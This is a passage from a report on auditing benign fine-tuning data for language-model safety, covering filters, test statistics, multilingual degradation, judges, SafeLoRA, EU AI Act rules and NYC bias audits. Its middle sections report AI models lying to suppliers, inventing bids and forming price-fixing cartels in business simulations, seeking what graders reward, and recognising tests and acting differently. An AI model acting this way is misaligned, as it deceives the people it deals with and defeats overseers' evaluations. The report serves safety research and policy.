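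These interactions make it hard to choose a cutoff. A score calculated separately for each example doesn't reflect what else stays in the file, such as refusals that might offset the damage. Reddy and colleagues had to train models at several cutoffs and attack each one to find that removing 20% worked best for their ranking and 10% for the content judge. The best cutoff could be different for another dataset, and the ranking alone would not be enough to find it.

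Most of these filters also compare the data with a single reference set, which may not cover every kind of harm. Reddy and colleagues used a large and varied set, but they note that they did not try others or test for specific problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A dataset that teaches a model to flatter users might pass such a filter because flattery does not resemble instructions for a crime.

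Even within ordinary safety tests, one ranking can cover some harms better than others. When Li, Li and colleagues trained models on the examples LARF ranked most dangerous, compliance rose sharply for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but not significantly for physical harm or illegal activities. LARF may be poor at finding the examples that weaken refusals in those last two categories, or benign data may seldom weaken them. The overall attack success rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

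An auditor could use a separate reference set for each harm, and the tool that Reddy and colleagues released with SafeTulu already lets users filter by category. But each additional filter removes more data. If ten filters each removed 20% of the file at random and independently, only about 11% of the examples would remain. Real filters would overlap more, so the loss would be smaller. The auditor would still have no reference set for a harm that nobody had expected.

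## Testing the fine-tuned model instead of the data

A provider can train on the customer's file and test the resulting model, without needing rankings, cutoffs or reference sets. The test measures the behaviour that matters, so it captures the combined effect of the data, the starting model, the training recipe and the random seed. The provider doesn't have to work out which examples caused that behaviour. Testing also adds little work, because the provider has to train the model anyway.

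The customer learns that the model failed a test only after the training run, and the result doesn't show which examples to change. Like a reference set, a test covers only the harms that somebody thought to include.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful answers to the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, a standard collection of harmful requests in 44 categories. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{440}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

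$$(1-p)^{440}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/440}\approx 0.7\%$$

A rate of 0.7% would still mean nearly 7,000 harmful answers to a million harmful requests. The bound for any single kind of harm is far weaker because SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts per category. If a model gives no harmful answers to those ten, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers in that category is still 26%.

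Comparing two models takes more prompts. To detect a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it) at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to answer about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

prompts. A rise from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 prompts per model, and a rise from 10% to 15% about 680. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel out.

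It is harder to show that a rise is below a limit. With 440 prompts and rates around 10%, chance can move the measured difference by about 3.3 percentage points at the one-sided 95% level. To be confident that the true rise is under five points, the provider would have to measure a rise of no more than about 1.7 points. A model with a true rise of two points, well within the limit, would fail this test more than half the time.

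Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, a customer who trains ten equally unsafe models with different seeds has a 40% chance that at least one passes.

All these figures depend on the test prompts resembling real requests and the judge making no mistakes. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, for example, the 0.7% bound rises to about 0.85%.

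### The same training data in nine languages

Test prompts don't resemble real requests if they are in a language the model's users don't write in. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, measured how much this matters. They used a Google model to write 1,000 harmless English examples based on Dolly, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and had the model translate them into eight other languages. They then trained six small chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each of the nine language versions. They used three random seeds and two training lengths, added some extra runs, and evaluated 357 models in total, including the six originals.

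Each fine-tuned model answered the SORRY-Bench prompts in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers had corrected the translated prompts, and a judge model classified whether each answer complied with the prompt.

Training in English barely changed how often Gemma-3-4B complied with harmful prompts in English, and training in other languages generally made it comply with them less often. But after training on the Portuguese data, the model complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as the original had. A provider that tested only in English would have missed this increase. The ratio is so large partly because the original models usually complied less often in other languages than in English.

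The smallest models show other patterns. These are the shares of harmful prompts with which they complied:

| Model | Training language | English test, before → after | Test in the training language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
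| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

After Hindi training, Llama complied with more harmful prompts in English and fewer in Hindi, so it had to be tested in both languages. The Qwen model seems to have become safer, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged it. A test of general ability would not have been a reliable warning either, because some models that became more compliant with harmful prompts improved on a short general-knowledge test and others got worse.

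The study's main experiments were limited to models of at most 4 billion parameters and deliberately strong training settings. In a smaller experiment with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi, the effect also depended on the language. The Irish results are doubtful because native speakers judged 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate.

To detect a rise from 1% to 2% in each of the nine languages, a provider would need about 20,700 prompts per model. It could avoid most of these prompts by testing only in English and the languages in the customer's file, but users may write to the model in other languages.

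### Scores that depend on the judge and the benchmark

More prompts reduce sampling error but not other sources of variation, such as the training seed. The nine-point spread between seeds described earlier is about as wide as the full margin of error for a 440-prompt test at those scores, which is roughly four points either way.

Testing only one answer per prompt can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* shows two answers that the same fine-tuned Llama model gave to a request for insults aimed at Chinese and other Asian students. The model rebuked the user for xenophobia in one answer and called the students enemies and a danger to the nation in the other.

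Two answers that get the same mark from the judge may differ greatly in harm. When asked for political insults to use on a mother-in-law, a fine-tuned Llama model made a gloomy remark about the economy, and a Mistral model produced a string of abuse. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request, although Perspective API gave them toxicity scores of 0.04 and 0.90.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, compared benchmarks and judges directly. It used 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources to test four models fine-tuned on five benign datasets. After training on school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts, but more often on another set of plainly harmful prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca,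 the trend depended on the judge. Between the first and fifth pass through the data, the share of answers that Llama Guard marked as harmful fell, while the share that the SORRY-Bench judge marked as compliant rose overall.

Fine-tuning can also produce answers that the judge can't reliably assess. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions, teaches models to answer with a single letter. Some models then gave single letters in reply to harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured harm rate was 27.0% before training and 48.7% in its most accurate ARC-trained version. Much of that rise is probably the judge's error, since a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

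A broken model can look dangerous in one test and safe in another. After Hawkins and colleagues trained models for five passes through their data, compliance with harmful prompts often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, so that readers can spot incoherent answers. They also suggest rewriting harmful prompts in the format of the customer's task. For an ARC-trained model, those would be multiple-choice questions. Other researchers have found that harmful prompts in this format can get round refusals.

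A provider's rules may restrict how customers can independently test a hosted model. When the Canadian researchers ran SORRY-Bench on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material. They couldn't resolve the matter in time, so they left out the ten prompts that had probably triggered the warning.

### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Testing a model with harmful requests reveals only one kind of problem. A model may refuse all of them and still lie to a supplier while doing an ordinary job. For example, the business-skills training mentioned earlier contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. That training also covered robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic removed it for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, mentions the case in a discussion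 of training environments, so the training may have been a set of tasks to practise rather than a file of questions and answers.

Anthropic does not say when it discovered the effect. Ye and colleagues place the discovery after the release of Opus 4.7, which AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* dates to 16 April 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which reports how the next model behaved in a business simulation, appeared on 28 May. If Ye and colleagues are right, Anthropic noticed the effect within about six weeks of releasing Opus 4.7.

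The "Training data review" section of the system card describes a review of the model's behaviour during training, not an audit of the dataset. Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarize several hundred thousand transcripts of Opus 4.8 working on training tasks and to rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly one episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would reward, even where that differed from what the task was meant to achieve. Such a review can reveal unwanted behaviour before release, but only after training has started.

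Removing the component seems to have made the model worse at business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine company for a year, starting with $500. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. It still joined price-fixing agreements, but less often than earlier models, and it showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

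The missing training may not explain the whole difference. At the highest effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its record of past events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. At the lower "High" setting, Opus 4.8's balance was $5,787, 27% less than Opus 4.7's $7,971, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of the missing training. That comparison is not controlled either, because the two models may differ in other ways.

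Dishonesty also returned in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while setting a record average balance of $11,182. It is unclear whether the business training had returned or something else caused the dishonesty. Opus 4.6 had behaved similarly before Opus 4.7, so that training may never have been the only cause.

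Commercial success doesn't seem to require this behaviour. In a version of the simulation where models compete, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5.

### Models that recognize a test

A simulated test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model acts the same way in both, and it may not if it can tell them apart. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.8 for willingness to sabotage AI safety research. When asked, the model distinguished records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In one evaluation, it mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in 26.3% of cases, up from 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In another, the rate fell from 3.4% to 1.2%.

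Counting how often a model mentions being graded may underestimate how often it is aware of it. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal states showed awareness of being graded even when neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading.

A model that knows it is in a simulation could look either more or less honest than it is. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to fix prices because it expected the simulation to punish rule-breaking, which would make it look more honest than it is. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real, so it may have looked less honest than it would be with real customers. A provider that sees only the final score can't tell which of these happened.

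Anthropic offers two reasons not to dismiss its results. Weakening the internal signals associated with being tested changed the model's behaviour only modestly. The model also had more trouble recognizing tests built from real coding sessions, although these were almost entirely genuine, with a few artificial turns at the end. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi doubts that such testing counts as mitigation.

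Evaluation awareness probably matters less when a provider sends plain harmful requests to a small fine-tuned model than when it tests a capable model or looks for behaviour such as dishonesty, which testers have to observe in invented situations. Adding more of these situations doesn't help, because a model that recognizes one as artificial will probably recognize others written in the same way.

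### Protecting the model without judging the data

Instead of deciding which files are dangerous, a provider can train on every file in a way that is meant to preserve refusals. The simplest method is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers. If $S$ is the set of safety examples and $\ell$ the loss on one example, the training program now minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y;\theta)+\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

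The second sum supplies what ordinary fine-tuning lacks, a penalty for answering harmful requests badly.

Adding as few as five safety examples reduced the harm from the benign examples that Guan and colleagues had selected, but the effect depended on the kind of safety example. In one of the two public collections they compared, most answers were explicit refusals, and adding more examples steadily lowered the harmfulness score. In the other, BeaverTails, many answers were neutral, and adding more examples could raise the score slightly. Requiring every file to contain a certain number of safety examples would therefore not guarantee much.

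The figure of five is also specific to a very small dataset, with only 100 other examples. At the same ratio, the full Dolly data would require about 730 safety examples. It is also unclear whether English refusals would protect a model trained and used in Portuguese, or whether refusals of any kind would prevent dishonesty in business. Guan and colleagues also tried Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, but no balance they tried between the two easily removed the harm.

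Kim and colleagues showed that careful training settings can reduce the damage, but the benefit may not extend to every language. Hawkins and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a quarter of the original LoRA scaling factor, the number that multiplies the trained addition to the model.

| Model and training language | English test, strong → gentle setting | Test in the training language, strong → gentle setting |
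|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 72.0% → 36.8% | 60.3% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 76.8% → 44.8% | 42.0% → 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 50.5% → 43.0% | 13.7% → 25.3% |

All three models complied less often in English under the gentle setting, but in Hindi, Gemma hardly changed and Llama complied more often. A provider that chose its settings using English tests would overestimate the protection for Hindi speakers.

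Advice about the number of passes conflicts too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered, but in the same group's 2025 experiments, safety stayed at the reduced level or fell further. The studies used different datasets and judges, so a provider can't rely on either to choose a safe number of passes.

Another method, SafeLoRA, changes the model after fine-tuning and uses no data. It compares the model's weights before and after safety training, and treats the difference as the part of parameter space that matters for safety. If a LoRA update departs too far from that part, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it.

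SafeLoRA's results depend on the model and the task. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version scored 67.8%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary LoRA, and lowered the harm rate from 6.9% to 3.2%, below the original model's 5.1%. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was slightly less accurate than ordinary LoRA and had a higher harm rate, 9.7% compared with 5.7%. The SafeLoRA version chosen for the lowest measured harm still had a harm rate of 6.6%, and its accuracy was ten points lower. SafeLoRA also requires the weights from before safety training, which customers of a closed model don't have, so only the provider could apply it.

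## What laws, standards and fine-tuning services require

Most companies that fine-tune a language model have no legal duty to audit their data or to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating one. Some of its rules cover the training data and others cover how the finished system behaves, but the two sets apply to different companies from different dates.

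### Data quality under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the Act covers the training, validation and testing data of *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for and take steps to reduce biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

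None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, but left the quality criteria in Article 10 unchanged. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

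The 100 Dolly examples that Guan and colleagues selected would probably satisfy Article 10 if a company used them to build a high-risk question-answering system. Their answers are mostly correct, they suit the purpose, and questions such as one about a Henry Mancini record are not discriminatory. The best argument that they would fail relies on a less prominent duty to identify "data gaps or shortcomings" that prevent compliance with the rest of the Act. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a dataset with no refusals arguably has a gap if training on it makes the model unsafe. On this reading, compliance with the data rule depends on a test of behaviour, because a developer would have to train the model and test it to discover the gap.

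Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This resembles the safety certificate with its limit $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. But the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, which only have to suit the system's intended purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applications could test how well it ranks them without checking whether it will write malware on request.

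The European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, also covers data and testing in separate items. One item covers where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it, giving outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method. Another covers test procedures and signed test reports, including any potentially discriminatory effects of the system. A developer could complete both without recording whose examples outlier detection removed, or whether removing them made the model safer.

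### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large chat models that companies fine-tune. Providers must document the training data, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate how those models behave, including with adversarial tests. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

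Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the July 2025 guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the person doing the fine-tuning cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

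Almost no fine-tuning comes near this threshold. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so further training of the whole model would have to cover roughly 5 trillion to reach it. Ten thousand Alpaca examples contain about a million tokens, so five passes over them would use about a millionth of the threshold. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on ten thousand Alpaca examples raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 62%. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge also points out that fine-tuning on a modest dataset can materially change a model without reaching the threshold.

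The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that small developers could build on existing models without a heavy burden. That is reasonable, since few of them could afford to meet all of a provider's duties. But crossing the threshold would add little assurance about safety, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says the new provider only has to document the modification itself, meaning the changes made and the new training data. The guidelines are also not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

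The main EU rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems | The data | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Testing before release (Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Behaviour | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Documentation and summary of training data | Providers of general-purpose models | A record of the data | August 2025 |
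| Model evaluation | Providers of models with systemic risk | Behaviour | August 2025 |
| Ban on sexual images of children, and of adults without consent | Providers of any AI system | Behaviour | December 2026 |

The ban in the last row came with the 2026 amendments. It covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that lack adequate safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The regulation's preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training as examples of safeguards, which are adequate only if they demonstrably prevent the harm or reduce it enough. Whether a dataset-cleaning step is adequate therefore depends on its effect on what the system does. The ban mainly concerns images, video and audio, so it has little bearing on text-only models, but legislators could use the same structure for other harms.

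### Standards and datasheets

Standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into specific checks. A company that follows a European *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one, on quality management inside companies. The rest were still in development, including the work on data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), by James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, describes the group doing that work. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

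The international standards series ISO/IEC 5259, most of which appeared in 2024, defines measures of data quality for machine learning, such as accuracy, completeness, consistency, balance and representativeness. An auditor can calculate the share of missing values or the balance between languages from the file alone, and the result is the same whichever model the customer trains. But safety degradation depends on the model, as the Alpaca results for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed, so data with the same quality scores could lead to very different safety outcomes.

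Datasheets have a similar limit. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed them in 2018 as a standard set of questions for dataset publishers about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the AI Act requires developers to document versioning. A version record would at least identify the file that a safety certificate covers.

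A datasheet could include more than it usually does. One of the original datasheet questions is about tasks for which people should not use the dataset. Alpaca's publisher could answer it by citing Zhang and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1, along with the training recipe. This answer would warn users without claiming to cover every model, but it would go out of date with each new model, and the publisher would have to pay for the training runs.

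### What fine-tuning services check

Companies that sell fine-tuning have gone further than the law requires. When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' data with its Moderation API and a second filter based on GPT-4. By 2025, its documentation also described testing the finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and propaganda. If too many answers in one category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which category had failed. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service also described scanning the data for harmful content before training and testing the model's answers afterwards.

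Like any content filter, the data screen passes benign examples by definition, so it can't catch those that make a model unsafe. OpenAI's service accepted both the insecure code behind emergent misalignment and the number lists behind subliminal learning, and the researchers could use the resulting models.

The second check comes closer to a safety certificate, because it tests the customer's own model and sets a separate threshold for each category of harm. But OpenAI's documentation did not give the thresholds, so a customer whose model passed could not tell how safe it was. Keeping the test prompts secret may be justified, because a customer who knew them could train the model to refuse only those. That reason doesn't apply to the thresholds, the number of prompts or the languages used in testing.

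These checks also apply only to hosted models. In 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon let paying customers fine-tune models whose weights they could not download. A company that downloads Llama or Qwen and fine-tunes it on its own machines goes through no screening unless it sets up its own checks.

### New York's experience with compulsory bias audits

New York City requires audits in a simpler setting. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated tool to select job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

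The audit has to report an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group $a$:

$$\text{impact ratio}_a=\frac{\text{selection rate of }a}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is $0.4/0.5=0.8$. For tools that give candidates a score, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

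A rule that applied the impact ratio to dataset audits would have to specify whether to compare the rates at which examples are kept or removed. In the earlier example of a file with 9,000 English examples and 1,000 Hindi ones, the audit kept 96.7% of the English examples and 80% of the Hindi ones. The impact ratio for Hindi is therefore 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though the audit removed Hindi examples at six times the English rate.

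*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one to which it does not apply.

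A duty to audit "risky" fine-tuning data would have the same problem if customers decided which files were risky. Requiring an audit for every file above a certain size would be easier to enforce, but it would exempt small files, and Guan and colleagues did severe damage with only 100 examples. A service could avoid the problem by testing every model it trains, as OpenAI and Microsoft have described doing.

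The published audits were often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 of them, from 44 reports. An employer may rely on data pooled from other employers, so its audit may contain little or nothing about its own use of the tool. If too little real data exists, the auditor may use test data, which in one case consisted of candidate scores from a random number generator. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. These ratios came mostly from disagreements about which group to use for comparison. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

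Pooling would be at least as misleading for training data, because a supplier could cite a safe result from someone else's model and recipe.

Missing information caused the most trouble. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some candidates was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s_a$ of the $n_a$ people known to belong to group $a$, and $x$ people have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

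$$\frac{s_a}{n_a+x}\ \le\ \text{selection rate}_a\ \le\ \frac{s_a+x}{n_a+x}$$

if all of the unknown people belong to that group. Most of the impact ratios in the audits were above 0.8, but under this assumption 70% of them could have been below it. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. If the unknown candidates had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share would be 28%.

Fine-tuning files rarely record who wrote each example, so the gaps could be larger. Suppose the file in the Hindi example also contained 500 short messages whose language the auditor could not identify. If all of them were Hindi in Roman letters, the share of Hindi examples kept could be anywhere from 53% to 87%, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.55 to 0.90. Local Law 144 also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so an audit of a 10,000-example file could leave out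 any language with fewer than 200 examples.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The audit firm DCI Consulting, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, lists the city's reliance on complaints among the causes. Candidates seldom know that a tool has rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Users of a fine-tuned model are in a similar position, because they don't see the training data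 or the original model's answers.

The city has promised better enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the enforcing agency as more aggressive under its new commissioner, with more money and staff, but this concerns the agency's work in general, not hiring tools specifically.

### Who could check a claim about a dataset

To certify that fine-tuning data is safe, an auditor needs access to both the data and the model's weights. In a hosted service, only the provider has both, because customers upload their data but cannot see the weights. The provider also earns money from the customer, which is a reason to want an outside check.

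Both the customer and the provider have grounds to refuse an audit. The customer's file may contain trade secrets or private messages from its own clients, and the provider's weights are among its most valuable property. Auditors of hiring tools told researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed, even though the law required the audits. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give its full documentation to the AI Office on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

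The 2026 amendments improve access in some cases. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must inform it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. The amendments also let companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias. An auditor who wanted to compare flag rates between ethnic groups might need that permission.

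Cryptography can reduce how much anyone has to disclose. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash unpredictably. If a customer publishes the hash of its dataset, an auditor who later sees the data in private can confirm that it is the same file. The hash ties a certificate to one exact dataset without revealing its contents, but it does not show that anyone trained on that dataset.

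*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem. In its protocol, the trainer keeps a record of the run, including the examples in order, the code, the random seed and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The trainer commits to this record so that it cannot be changed later. A verifier then repeats the training for some of the intervals, starting from the saved copy, and checks that the result nearly matches the next one. The match need not be exact because computer chips introduce small numerical differences.

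Repeating a pretraining run would take as much compute as the original, so the protocol adds a statistical test that needs less. A model usually fits examples better just after training on them. If the loss on the declared examples does not drop as expected from one saved copy of the model to a later one, the trainer probably used something else. The test is better at detecting that a trainer left out much of the declared data than at detecting a small amount of extra data. This is a serious weakness for benign fine-tuning, since a few selected examples can be enough to do damage.

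Fine-tuning runs have the advantage of being short. Wang, Xu and colleagues' panda run took 42 minutes on a single chip, so a verifier could repeat all of it and wouldn't need the statistical test. The verifier would still need the starting model's weights, which a provider such as OpenAI would be unlikely to share.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* could remove that obstacle by letting a trainer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues produced such proofs for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. One pass over Dolly with a batch size of 64 takes 229 steps, so proving a run of that length would take more than two days even for this classifier, and Llama-2-7B-Chat has about 700 times as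 many parameters.

A faster proof would still establish only which data produced the model. A trainer could prove that it had used only Guan and colleagues' 100 Dolly examples, and the model would be no safer. The proof becomes useful for safety when someone also tests the model and publishes the model's hash with the results. An outsider could then confirm that the results came from that model and that the model was trained on that dataset, and would have to judge only whether the test was good enough.
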